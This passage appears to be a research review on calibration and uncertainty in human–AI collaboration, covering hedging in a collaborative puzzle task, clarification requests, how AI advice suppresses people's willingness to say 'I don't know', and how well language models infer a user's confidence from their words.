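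Entropy also missed errors that came from misreading the images. When written descriptions replaced the images, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 58% to 72%, but its entropy rose slightly instead of falling.

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) reports a similar mistake in models that read a conversation but took no part in it. Two people with slightly different maps had talked through a route, and the model judged whether both meant the same landmark by a given phrase. In one case, the speaker's map had two parked vans and the listener's had one, and they meant different vans. Without the maps, Qwen3-VL-8B caught 68% of the cases in which the two people had not settled on the same landmark. With both maps it caught 52%, although its overall accuracy improved. Its expected calibration error was 0.09 when the partners agreed and 0.40 when they didn't. The model seems to have assumed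 that if both people could mean the same landmark, they did. The effect was clearest in this model and varied across the four others in the study.

### How often the Worker asks

A Worker that has identified its doubt can communicate it by asking a question. Poelitz and colleagues counted how often each model asked one in the replayed conversations.

| Share of instructions that led to a clarification request | Pieces as images | Pieces as text |
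|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |

The models seldom asked for clarification, and GPT-5.5 asked much less than its predecessor. They were able to ask well, since nearly all of their requests named the pieces in question. With images, GPT-5 asked on 22% of the turns where the Worker in the original recording had gone wrong and on 11% of those where it had been right. The difference was too small to be reliable for GPT-5 with text, and for the other two models with either images or text. This is a rough test of whether the models asked when they needed to, because a turn that misled GPT-4.1 in the original experiment might not have misled GPT-5.

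The models held back more often when their entropy was high, but entropy predicts poorly which placements are wrong. With images, its AUROC for detecting a model's own errors was between 0.55 and 0.66. Hedging whenever entropy was above its median would have covered 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones.

A model may also act at a level of doubt where a partner would rather be asked. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B could abstain but kept answering until its confidence fell below about 39%. That threshold may suit a quiz with no penalty for guessing, but in the puzzle a wrong piece can stay on the board unnoticed, while asking takes one message.

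Asking more often is not enough if the questions are poor. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) gave models three colour grids and a person's description of one, and told them to ask a question if they were uncertain. GPT-5-mini asked questions on 13% of the items. These were harder for it. In an earlier test without questions, it got 71% of them right, compared with 91% of all items. Yet its five attempts at each item in that test agreed 99% of the time on average, so checking whether its answers varied would have revealed almost no doubt. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked questions on 24% of the items, but only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task. After a person answered them, its accuracy on those items fell from 78% to 74%.

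*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people rarely responded to an ambiguous reference with a direct question, while language models sometimes did. People who can watch each other's actions may be able to wait until a misunderstanding shows, but waiting would not help a Helper who can't see the board.

Newer models still have trouble with this. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), agents built on 11 models made changes before seeking clarification in 38.8% of runs with an ambiguous request. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a matching game in which the players had separate views. All eight asked more questions when they had less information, and tended to report lower confidence. But their confidence still often exceeded their accuracy, especially when they had to find the missing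 details themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 88% of the items when it was given a full description, but 57% when it started with no information and had to ask yes-or-no questions.

### What the Helper accepts

The Helper carries out the remaining steps. Poelitz and colleagues asked 210 adults in the United Kingdom to take the Helper's place in recorded conversations between a person and GPT-4.1. For each of the Worker's replies, participants rated how likely the Worker was to have placed the right piece and how confident it sounded. They then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The recordings came from the first two puzzles in sessions without a shared view, where only about 36% of the placements were right.

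Each participant saw one of five versions of the conversations, and the pieces placed were the same in all of them:

- The default version kept the Worker's original messages, which often just repeated the Helper's description.
- The described version added a precise description of the piece the Worker had placed.
- The version with truth-based hedges added the descriptions and also an expression of doubt on about half of the wrong moves. The researchers chose these moves knowing which ones were wrong.
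- The version with entropy-based hedges added the descriptions and put the same expression of doubt on moves where the model's belief entropy was above 1.34 nats.
- The visible-board version kept the original messages but showed the Worker's board.

| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| Described | 79% | 57% | 86 |
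| Truth-based hedges | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| Entropy-based hedges | 60% | 50% | 57 |
| Visible board | 65% | 30% | 83 |

With the default messages, people accepted right and wrong moves at almost the same rate, and their ratings distinguished the two no better than chance. If 36% of the moves were right, these participants made the correct decision about 43% of the time. Rejecting every move would have been correct 64% of the time, but it would have left every puzzle unfinished.

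Adding a description cut the acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, barely changed the acceptance of right ones, and did not make the Worker sound any less confident. The Helper knows the target and only needs to hear what the Worker did. A Helper who wanted a clockwise spiral and reads that the Worker has placed a counter-clockwise one can spot the mistake without knowing how sure the Worker was. Most readers in the exam experiment by Steyvers and colleagues knew too little about the subject to spot mistakes this way. When people could see the board, they also rejected more of the Worker's mistakes while still thinking it sounded confident.

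This is also the easiest of the improvements to put into practice, but the descriptions in the experiment were always accurate. A model that misreads an image might describe the piece it meant to place instead of the one it placed.

Truth-based hedges cut the acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, and the overall result was statistically indistinguishable from showing people the board. This shows how much people could gain from well-placed hedges, but no real system could use truth-based ones. They depend on knowing which moves are wrong, and a system that knew that would do better to choose another piece. A real system could use entropy-based hedges, but people given those did much worse.

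### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

The two kinds of hedge made the Worker sound about equally unsure but differed in where they appeared. The truth-based method hedged 36 moves, all of them wrong. The entropy-based method hedged 42, of which 29 were wrong and 13 right. The table shows how often people accepted each type of move with descriptions alone and with hedges added.

| Type of move | Truth-based hedges | Entropy-based hedges |
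|---|---|---|
| Wrong and hedged | 59% → 34% | 57% → 41% |
| Right but hedged | (none) | 87% → 49% |
| Wrong but not hedged | 51% → 37% | 56% → 62% |
| Right and not hedged | 79% → 74% | 69% → 72% |

Hedges made people less willing to accept a move, whether or not it was right. Acceptance fell most on the 13 right moves that the entropy-based method hedged by mistake. It rose slightly on wrong moves that this method failed to hedge, perhaps because people found the lack of a hedge reassuring. With truth-based hedges, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell. Seeing doubt next to descriptions that didn't match may have led people to read the other descriptions more closely. These subgroups are small, and even the 16-point drop in acceptance of wrong moves with entropy-based hedges was not statistically significant.

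About 64% of all the placements were wrong, and 69% of the entropy-based hedges were on wrong moves, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well. The early puzzles were harder for the model than the full set, and on the turns that the researchers drew on for the human study, its elicited belief had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The experiment therefore tested the effect of hedges that carry almost no information. Hedges might help if the model's confidence separated right from wrong moves even moderately well, but this experiment didn't test that.

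Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges based on the model's own entropy can do more harm than good. With these hedges, people accepted wrong moves 7 percentage points less often and right moves about 18 points less often than with descriptions alone. If accepting a wrong move is as bad as rejecting a right one, the hedges help overall only when fewer than about 27% of the moves are right. If it is three times as bad, they help when fewer than about 53% are right. But neither difference was statistically significant, so the evidence that these hedges failed to help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

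An older experiment with programmers also compared well-placed and badly placed signs of doubt (*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, 2023). Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers faulty code from Codex, an early code-writing model. Some versions highlighted the parts with the lowest token probabilities, and others the parts a programmer would probably need to change. Programmers kept 35% of the code highlighted as likely to need changes, compared with 54% of the same code when nothing was highlighted. Highlights based on token probability made little difference (74% kept, compared with 77% without highlights) and saved no time.

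The programmers seem to have ignored the bad highlights, whereas bad hedges led participants in the puzzle study to turn down right moves. One likely reason for the difference is that the programmers could read and test the code. The better highlights also had an advantage similar to that of the truth-based hedges, because they were based on other people's corrections to the same code. Badly chosen cues can also make people agree with the AI more, as happened when *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) showed people the uncertainty of individual tokens. The paper suggests that such cues can increase agreement without helping people find errors.

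### Judging a recording and working with a partner

Participants in the puzzle study could ask for an explanation, but asking did not change the recording, so they never found out whether a question would have settled the matter. Unlike Marvin's partners, they also had no chance to learn how reliable the Worker's hedges were. All the messages they judged were based on the work of a single model, GPT-4.1, which newer models have since surpassed.

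Live interaction doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 89 pairs matched pictures of baskets over four rounds, with one partner describing the baskets and the other picking them out. When two people worked together, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points a round, and they needed far fewer words. When a person described the baskets to an AI, GPT-5.2, accuracy didn't reliably change. When the AI described them to a person, accuracy fell by about 15 points a round, even though both could ask questions freely.

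People may not notice when such a collaboration is going badly. After judging the puzzle recordings, participants rated the interaction on five-point scales. Those who had seen only the default messages gave it 4.1 for both smoothness and how well the AI had understood the Helper. Those who could see the board, including the wrong pieces on it, gave it 3.0 for smoothness and 3.3 for understanding.

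## How well people know their own uncertainty, and how AI advice changes it

Judging a partner's confidence is a problem for the model too. Suppose a programmer is 80% sure that a bug is in the login function and tells a coding agent that it is there. Even if the agent knew the 80% figure exactly, it would learn only how accurate the programmer thinks they are, and the programmer may be badly calibrated. If the programmer became 80% sure by reading the agent's last message, the agent would also learn almost nothing new from the figure.

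### Hard questions and easy ones

On average, people tend to be too sure of their answers, but the error depends on difficulty. People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* found this effect in quiz answers, and *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* found it in nurses working through a clinical simulation. The nurses also got worse at telling their right judgements from their wrong ones as the task became harder.

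Even a perfectly rational person would show some underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones if they couldn't tell which were which. Suppose a quiz has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a player who can't tell them apart gets 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. Their overall accuracy is 75%, so 75% is the right confidence to state every time. A researcher who can tell the questions apart will find the player 15 points underconfident on the easy ones and 15 points overconfident on the hard ones. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* derives the effect similarly for visual judgements. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) favour a related explanation, that confidence is a noisy signal and changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder.

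How overconfident people appear also depends on which questions they are asked. A quiz full of trick questions makes almost anyone look overconfident, and *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* notes that overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers draw the questions at random from a natural setting. A user's questions to an AI aren't a random sample either. People probably bring it the problems they are stuck on, where they are likely to be overconfident.

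*From a Measure of Confidence to a Measure of the Level of Knowledge* reports that people are also more confident in answers that most others would give, even when those answers are wrong. Many users could therefore confidently tell a model the same misconception.

A person's general level of confidence also reveals little about their skill. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people guessed from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Over the first 40 guesses, which people made alone, the correlation between a person's average confidence and their accuracy was only 0.17.

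Language models show the hard-easy effect as well. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and found that they averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, they told the models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked them to guess the age at death. The models then estimated how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers compared these estimates with real probabilities from US life tables. On average, the models were overconfident at the one-year margin (34.2% confidence when the real probability was 9.6%) and underconfident at the 20-year margin (80.5% when it was 92.0%). The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed the real probabilities much more closely than the other six (an average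 correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48).

### People and models on the same questions

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared humans and AI directly in a live quiz. Expert writers wrote 243 questions, each a series of increasingly easy clues to a single answer. A team could interrupt at any point, so interrupting showed that it was sure enough to risk being wrong. On one question, GPT-4o interrupted early with "Rodin statues" and lost five points. The human team waited for more clues, answered "Van Gogh self-portraits" and won ten.

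Seventeen teams of experienced players competed against GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7b-Instruct. The models interrupted with wrong answers more often than the people did, and GPT-4 was especially prone to interrupting too early. For most of each question, most human teams were less likely than the best models to have the right answer, but they had a better balance of right and wrong interruptions.

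The study also separated confidence from knowledge by having fifteen players write down a guess after every clue and say whether they would have interrupted with it. For most of the question, when they had the right answer, players would have interrupted more than half the time and models less than 45% of the time. When they had a wrong answer, players were usually less likely than models to interrupt.

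Sung and colleagues had the models interrupt once their confidence passed a threshold, which they had set using older questions not written to fool models. A threshold that was too low could make a model interrupt with wrong answers, but it would also make the model interrupt more often when it was right. These models interrupted less often than the players when they were right, so their confidence must have been worse than the players' at separating right answers from wrong ones.

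The contest favoured people. The writers revised each question until GPT-3.5 failed on the early clues, while keeping it answerable for humans, and the players were hobbyists with long practice at judging when they knew enough to answer. The top quarter of teams had more than twice the best model's rate of correct interruptions, but some weaker teams did no better than the models. Newer models have since replaced the three tested, so the quiz is better evidence that practised people can know their own limits than that people in general still do so better than models.

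### When advice replaces "I don't know"

Advice can change how sure people are and whether they answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. They typed their answers and could always leave a blank or write "I don't know". Only some participants could get advice from an AI.

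The researchers wanted the advice to be wrong, so they picked details that online text seldom mentions and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong. In the first experiment, people queried the model live, and about 10% of their requests failed. After that, the researchers showed one of three recorded answers to each question. For Asenath's pet, these were a monkey, a falcon and a dove. (It is a cat.)

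In experiments 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Experiments 3 and 4 repeated these terms beside every question. Experiment 4 also displayed the advice automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | "I don't know": without AI → with AI | Right answers: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI | 36% → 6% | (not reported) |
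| 1b, recorded answers | 44% → 3% | (not reported) |
| 2, nothing at stake | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3, nothing at stake | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4, nothing at stake | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

When nothing was at stake, overall accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI advice to 9.2% with it. In experiment 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With nothing at stake, their average rating was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. The largest of the five falls in accuracy, from 44% to 3%, was in experiment 1b. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, presents that fall alongside the confidence ratings from experiment 2 as if they belonged together.

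Without AI, then, people in experiment 2 had an average confidence of about 30% and got 28% right. They judged their own ignorance well, perhaps because the questions were so obviously obscure. With AI, their average confidence was about 76% and they got 10% right. (These averages include the "I don't know" responses, so they measure calibration only roughly.)

Some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, because wrong answers rose from 55% of the total to 89% with the advice. If people had used it only when they had no idea, the share of right answers would not have fallen. Many seem to have copied the advice. By the researchers' answer key, one or two of the 18 recorded answers were acceptable (a green turtle and, arguably, white football shirts), so someone who copied every time would have got 6% to 11% right on average. The groups with AI and nothing at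 stake got 7% to 11%.

Having money at stake helped a little. In experiment 2, people with money at stake asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for people without, and got more answers right. But under the payment terms, answering makes money on average only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right, and people with AI still almost never declined to answer. At the stated rates, they would have lost about 6 cents a question, while people without AI would have lost about 1 cent. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people answered "I don't know", but none of the three experiments supported this. In experiment 3, money raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it.

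### What wrong advice can and cannot show

Accuracy fell because of the experiments' design, since anyone who relied on advice this bad was bound to make mistakes. Relying on AI advice might well have helped on ordinary questions. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three missed the hardest one, about the car a character drives, but were often right on the others. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show how much less often people would say "I don't know" if the advice were usually right.

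They argue that because the advice was wrong, people's reliance on it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. That doesn't seem to follow, because participants had no way of knowing the advice was wrong and the experiment gave them no feedback. Someone who had found that chatbots answer about three in four film questions correctly could reasonably take the chatbot's answer and feel about 75% sure. The recorded answers were also fluent and unhedged, which people tend to take as a sign of accuracy.

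The change in confidence matters more for a model trying to judge what its user knows. Once advice was available, people's confidence had little to do with their own knowledge of the films. A model that took a participant's 76% confidence as a sign of knowledge would have been mistaking the effect of its own assertiveness for that knowledge. The experiments provide less evidence about how participants worded their doubts, because the researchers counted a tentative "green?" like any other answer.

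### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

In the film experiments, people received advice on the question they were answering. The income experiment by Li and colleagues tested whether advice affected judgements that people made before seeing any advice on them. Participants judged 40 profiles alone, then 40 alongside an AI, then 40 more alone. In the middle set, they gave their own guess and confidence for each profile before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%. People's own guesses were right about 64% of the time.

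In the second round, the gap between people's average confidence and the AI's shrank by about 0.42 standard deviations, even though people stated their confidence before seeing the AI's for that profile. In the third round, with the AI gone, the gap was still about 0.30 standard deviations smaller than in the first. People's accuracy didn't change. Whether the AI advised people, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched made no detectable difference. But among people who learned after each guess whether it was right, the gap in the third round was no longer reliably smaller than in the first.

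The drift towards the AI's confidence made calibration worse for most participants. In the second round, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level took their confidence further from their accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so the drift improved their calibration. The other 44 were underconfident. The weak correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy also fell, from 0.17 to 0.06 and then 0.03, and the last two values are not distinguishable from zero.

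These results don't establish that the AI changed people's confidence, because everyone worked with the same AI and nobody did all three rounds alone. Most people started out less confident than the AI, so growing familiarity with the task could also have raised their confidence towards its level. Li and colleagues reply that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general rise in confidence would not explain. Psychologists have also seen pairs of people converge in this way. A stronger test would add a second group working with an AI that reported 60% confidence.

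Seeing the advice itself had a larger effect. Among people who had the AI as an adviser, average confidence was 7.9 points away from the AI's before they saw its answers and 3.0 points away in their final decisions.

This makes it easy for a model to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a bug must be in one of two functions. A model is 70% sure it is in the first, and a user who is right 70% of the time about such things independently picks the first as well. The two judgements then multiply as odds:

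(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 5.4, or a probability of about 84%.

If the user picked the first function because the model had just named it, their agreement adds no evidence, and the model should stay at 70%. A model that couldn't distinguish this from independent agreement would rise to 84%, which is 14 points too confident. If it then reported that figure, the user might sound even more confident in their next message.

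### Training people to judge themselves

Since feedback weakened the drift, it might help to improve people's calibration before they get any advice. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the same kind of income task. In one experiment, 241 people made guesses without AI. Some had to think of reasons why their guess might be wrong before stating their confidence, some bet coins on each guess, and some first practised on 20 profiles, with feedback on where they had been too sure or not sure enough. Compared with a control group, thinking of reasons and practising with feedback both improved calibration, while betting did not. Thinking of reasons was the most tiring. The control group had the worst calibration, but rated its own confidence as more appropriate than either of the improved groups rated theirs.

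In the next experiment, 57 people had the practice session with feedback and 60 did not, and both groups then worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The trained group's final answers were more accurate. Trained people were less likely to end up wrong when the AI was right, but the training made no reliable difference when the AI was wrong. Some of the benefit may have come from the practice rather than from better calibration, because the trained group had seen the right answers to 20 extra profiles, and its guesses were 78% accurate before any advice.

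Training also made people more likely to side with whichever partner was more confident. That is sensible on average, but trained people made more errors than untrained ones when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Such cases are common even when an AI is well calibrated. In the group's first experiment, the AI had low confidence on ten profiles and was right on six of them, and it had high confidence on ten and was wrong on one, so its confidence was misleading on 7 of the 20.

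### Recording a judgement before the advice

A simpler precaution is to record the user's judgement before showing them the model's. Both income experiments worked this way, as does a card game that records players' confidence before they get advice. The model's advice on a question can't have influenced a judgement made before it was shown, so if the two agree, the model can count the user's judgement as separate evidence. The difference between the user's first and final judgements also shows how far the advice moved them. When people in the experiment by Li and colleagues disagreed with their AI adviser at first, they switched to its answer at least 62% of the time. A model given only their final answers would have counted those switches as independent support.

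Stating confidence first protects it only from the AI's answer to the current question. People in that experiment always gave their own confidence first, but it still moved towards the level the AI had shown on earlier profiles. In a long task, a user's view of the fifth step depends partly on what the model said about the first four. The user's opening message is the only record that none of the model's replies can have influenced, and collecting it takes no extra work.

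Each first judgement also takes time. Ma and colleagues point out that the method doesn't suit work where speed matters, and that people don't normally put a number on their confidence while deciding. A programmer who has to diagnose every bug before seeing the agent's diagnosis gains much less from delegating the work. Asking people to rate their confidence may also change their answers. In the film experiments with nothing at stake, people without AI said "I don't know" 17% of the time when they also had to rate their confidence, and between 32% and 44% when they did not. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the rating encouraged people to guess, though they did not compare the two versions directly.

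## Whether a model can tell how sure someone else is

A programmer who tells a coding agent "it's probably the login function" is indicating how sure they are. To estimate the programmer's confidence, the agent needs to know roughly what probability people mean by "probably". It also has to set aside its own opinion about whether the login function is at fault. By 2024, many language models knew roughly what people mean by such words, but they were much less reliable at keeping their own opinions out of the estimate.

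### Putting a number on a phrase

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested both abilities with sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". The reader had to say how likely Sonia thinks rain is, from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The researchers used 14 phrases, including "almost certain", "possible", "uncertain" and "very unlikely".

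The researchers first asked 94 people how they interpreted the phrases in non-verifiable statements, which nobody could check from the sentence alone, such as a statement that the speaker's boss has two pets. Readers have no opinion about the boss's pets, so their answers should depend only on the phrase. Each person judged every phrase twice, which gave 188 answers per phrase.

The researchers then scored each new answer by the share of those 188 that matched it exactly. If 30% of people answered 20 for "unlikely", an answer of 20 would score 30. Always giving the most common answer would average 27.6 across the 14 phrases, while individual people averaged 17.6.

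Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than the average person, with GPT-4 at 24.4 and Gemini at 25.4. People disagree about what these phrases mean, and the scoring penalizes unusual readings. The models gave common readings, so their higher scores don't mean they understood the phrases better than people do. Such a model can usually guess what an average speaker means, but it could still misjudge a user who says "probably" when they are 55% sure.

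### When the model has its own opinion

The researchers next used 60 verifiable statements, some true and some false, based on easy trivia questions, such as that the capital of Peru is Lima. The task was still to judge how likely the speaker thought each statement was. Agreement with the original 94 people fell by an average of 4.3 points for the models and 0.9 for people. The six models with the highest agreement gave answers that were on average 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones, while people's answers shifted much less.

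The size of the shift depended on the phrase. Most models moved by about 6 points for "uncertain", but the gap for "possible" was 49.5 points. On another 400 statements, taken from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed a significant shift, and the averages ranged from 5.9 to 17.3 points. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for other answers a model might give besides its most probable one. It was 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT.

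The same thing can happen in ordinary writing tasks. In June 2024, the researchers gave ChatGPT two similar passages in which scientists thought a claim "probable", and asked for headlines. When the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. It wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link" when the claim was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism. ChatGPT's view of vaccines was correct, but its vaccine headline understated how sure the scientists in the passage were.

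Belem and colleagues interpret the shift as a failure of theory of mind, in which the models confused their own belief with the speaker's. But part of the shift could be reasonable. Suppose that half of the speakers who say "likely" are 65% sure and half are 85% sure, and that both groups are well calibrated. The surer speakers are right more often, so they make up 57% of those who say "likely" about something true, but only 30% of those who say it about something false. A reader who knows whether the statement is true should therefore estimate the speaker's confidence at about 76% if it is true and 71% if it is false. That 5-point gap is close to the models' average of 7, but this reasoning can't plausibly explain the 49.5-point gap for "possible".

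In a shared task, the model also has only its own opinion to go on, which may be wrong. If the bug is in the login function but the agent doubts it, the agent will tend to underestimate how sure the programmer is. It may then give the programmer's view less weight both because it disagrees and because the programmer seems unsure, which counts its own doubt twice when the programmer's correction would be most useful.

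### Signs from newer models

All ten of those models are now old, and the closest repeat with newer ones tests only the first ability. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 phrases conveys. They compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people but gave somewhat higher probabilities, especially for "possible" (about 51%, compared with 37% for people).

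In another test, each model described a given number with a phrase, then converted the phrase back to a number in a separate request. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by an average of 4.5 points. GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, was off by 26.8 points, which is worse than the 25 expected from always answering 50. A small model may therefore still misread a user's hedges even if the best models don't. But the test had no speakers and no true or false statements, so it can't show whether the newer models' own opinions still affect how they interpret hedges.

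A benchmark called KaBLE gives some reason to think the problem continued after the first study. In one of its tasks, a model must acknowledge a belief the user has just stated. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, published in November 2025, reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on this task fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the user's belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

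The models may have been correcting the user rather than failing to represent the belief. In *Belief in the Machine*, an earlier version of the work, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) found that models scored 80.7% on questions about a third person's beliefs and 54.4% on questions about the user's. A model that couldn't represent false beliefs at all should have had trouble with both. KaBLE's questions also cover only whether someone holds a belief, not how strongly they hold it.

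One precaution is to tell the model to ignore what it knows. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) includes a prompt for rating how confident a sentence sounds, with instructions to judge only the sentence's tone and wording, "without using any external or prior knowledge". This is easy to do but may not be enough, since the models Belem and colleagues tested shifted their answers even though the question was explicitly about the speaker's view.

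### Predicting certainty from a conversation

Users often don't say how sure they are, so a model may have to judge their certainty from the whole conversation. *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (Sicilia and Alikhani, 2025) tested this on three collections of real dialogues. In one, strangers got to know each other over video and then rated how much they liked their partner. In another, people negotiated over camping supplies and rated their satisfaction with the deal. In the third, users talked to a person playing a booking system, and crowd workers later judged how satisfied the users seemed.

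These ratings don't measure how sure anyone was. To get probabilities, the researchers changed the question to how certain a speaker was of being "more satisfied than would occur by chance", and calculated the answer by comparing the speaker's rating with the others. For example, one negotiator's rating became a probability of 11%, while Llama 3.1 70B predicted 40%.

The models gave their predictions on a ten-point scale. Used directly, these were far worse than giving the average probability every time. The researchers therefore used 100 examples to fit a straight line from a model's predictions P̂ to the speakers' probabilities:

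adjusted prediction = αP̂ + β, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

They then measured the share of variance that the adjusted predictions explained in new conversations:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

An R² of 0% means the predictions are no better than guessing the average, and 100% means they are perfect. The table shows results for seven models. For the four smaller ones, ten predictions were averaged for each conversation.

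| Conversations | Who gave the rating | Average R² | Best model's R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers on video calls | The speaker | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Negotiations over supplies | The speaker | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Booking conversations | Crowd workers | 4.2% | 6.8% |

The best result was GPT-4o's 6.8% reduction in squared error on the booking conversations, which the researchers report as "up to 7%". This is a small improvement, because cutting squared error by 7% reduces the typical error by only about 3.6%. If predicting the average were off by 25 points, the model would be off by about 24. An agent could not use such an estimate to decide whether a particular user needed a second opinion.

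Sicilia and Alikhani also tried telling the models each speaker's age, sex, race and education. Across the video calls and negotiations, this raised R² from 2.2% to 3.3% for GPT-4o and from 2.5% to 3.2% for Mixtral 8x22B. It lowered the average for the four smaller models from 0.4% to −0.3% when they made a single prediction. A gain of about one percentage point is a weak reason to collect this information from users, and using it could lead a model to judge someone's confidence by a stereotype.

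### False uncertainty

An agent deciding whether to trust a user also needs to know whether the user's confidence is justified. Sicilia and Alikhani define a person's false uncertainty as

false uncertainty = P − p

where P is the probability the person gives to an outcome and p is its true probability. A programmer who is 90% sure of a diagnosis that has a 60% chance of being right has a false uncertainty of +30 points. A negative value means the person is underconfident.

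The definition comes from the Brier score, a common measure of how good a forecast is. It is the squared difference between P and the outcome O, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For a given P and p, its average splits into two parts:

average of (P − O)² = p(1 − p) + (P − p)²

The first part is chance, which even a perfect forecaster can't avoid, and the second is the square of the person's false uncertainty. For the programmer, the parts are 0.24 and 0.09. Squaring hides whether the person was too sure or not sure enough, so the researchers keep the difference unsquared.

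In the video calls, each person had also guessed how much their partner liked them, and the models had to predict how far that guess was from the partner's actual feelings. Nearly every method did worse than always predicting the average. The best method, which trained a separate program on numerical representations of the conversation, had an R² of 0.3%.

One reason is that false uncertainty combines two estimates, and errors in both affect the result. The models also tended to predict values close to zero, as if people usually knew how much their partners liked them. In reality, people were often wrong by a wide margin in one direction or the other. A coding agent that made the same mistake would treat a confident user as a correct one. (These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.)

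### From a correct belief to a correct action

An accurate picture of a user's beliefs helps only if the agent acts on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that models match people on static theory-of-mind tests but do not reliably use their representations of beliefs when planning. They often do so only when something in the task explicitly prompts them to.

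*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which a model played a character who couldn't hear a remark or didn't know the language it was in, although the remark was in the model's input. Most of the open-weight models correctly identified what the character could perceive, but in most of their replies the character used information it couldn't have had.

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) measured this gap in tasks where a program could check both the beliefs and the actions. The models included Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6.1 Sol and three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5.

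In the scheduling task, five people share their calendars, and then some appointments become impossible to move. Either everyone hears about the changes or only some people do. The model reads the whole story, then has to say what each person believes about all the calendars and propose the five-meeting schedule that would be best given what that person knows. Someone who hasn't heard that a slot is blocked should still propose it.

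| Scheduling task, out of 455 | Beliefs entirely right | Best schedule found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 455 | 309 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 440 | 400 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66 | 227 |

Claude got every belief right but found the best schedule only 68% of the time. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model found the best schedule more than three times as often as it got every belief right. The best schedule may depend on only a few calendar entries, so a model can find it while being wrong about other entries.

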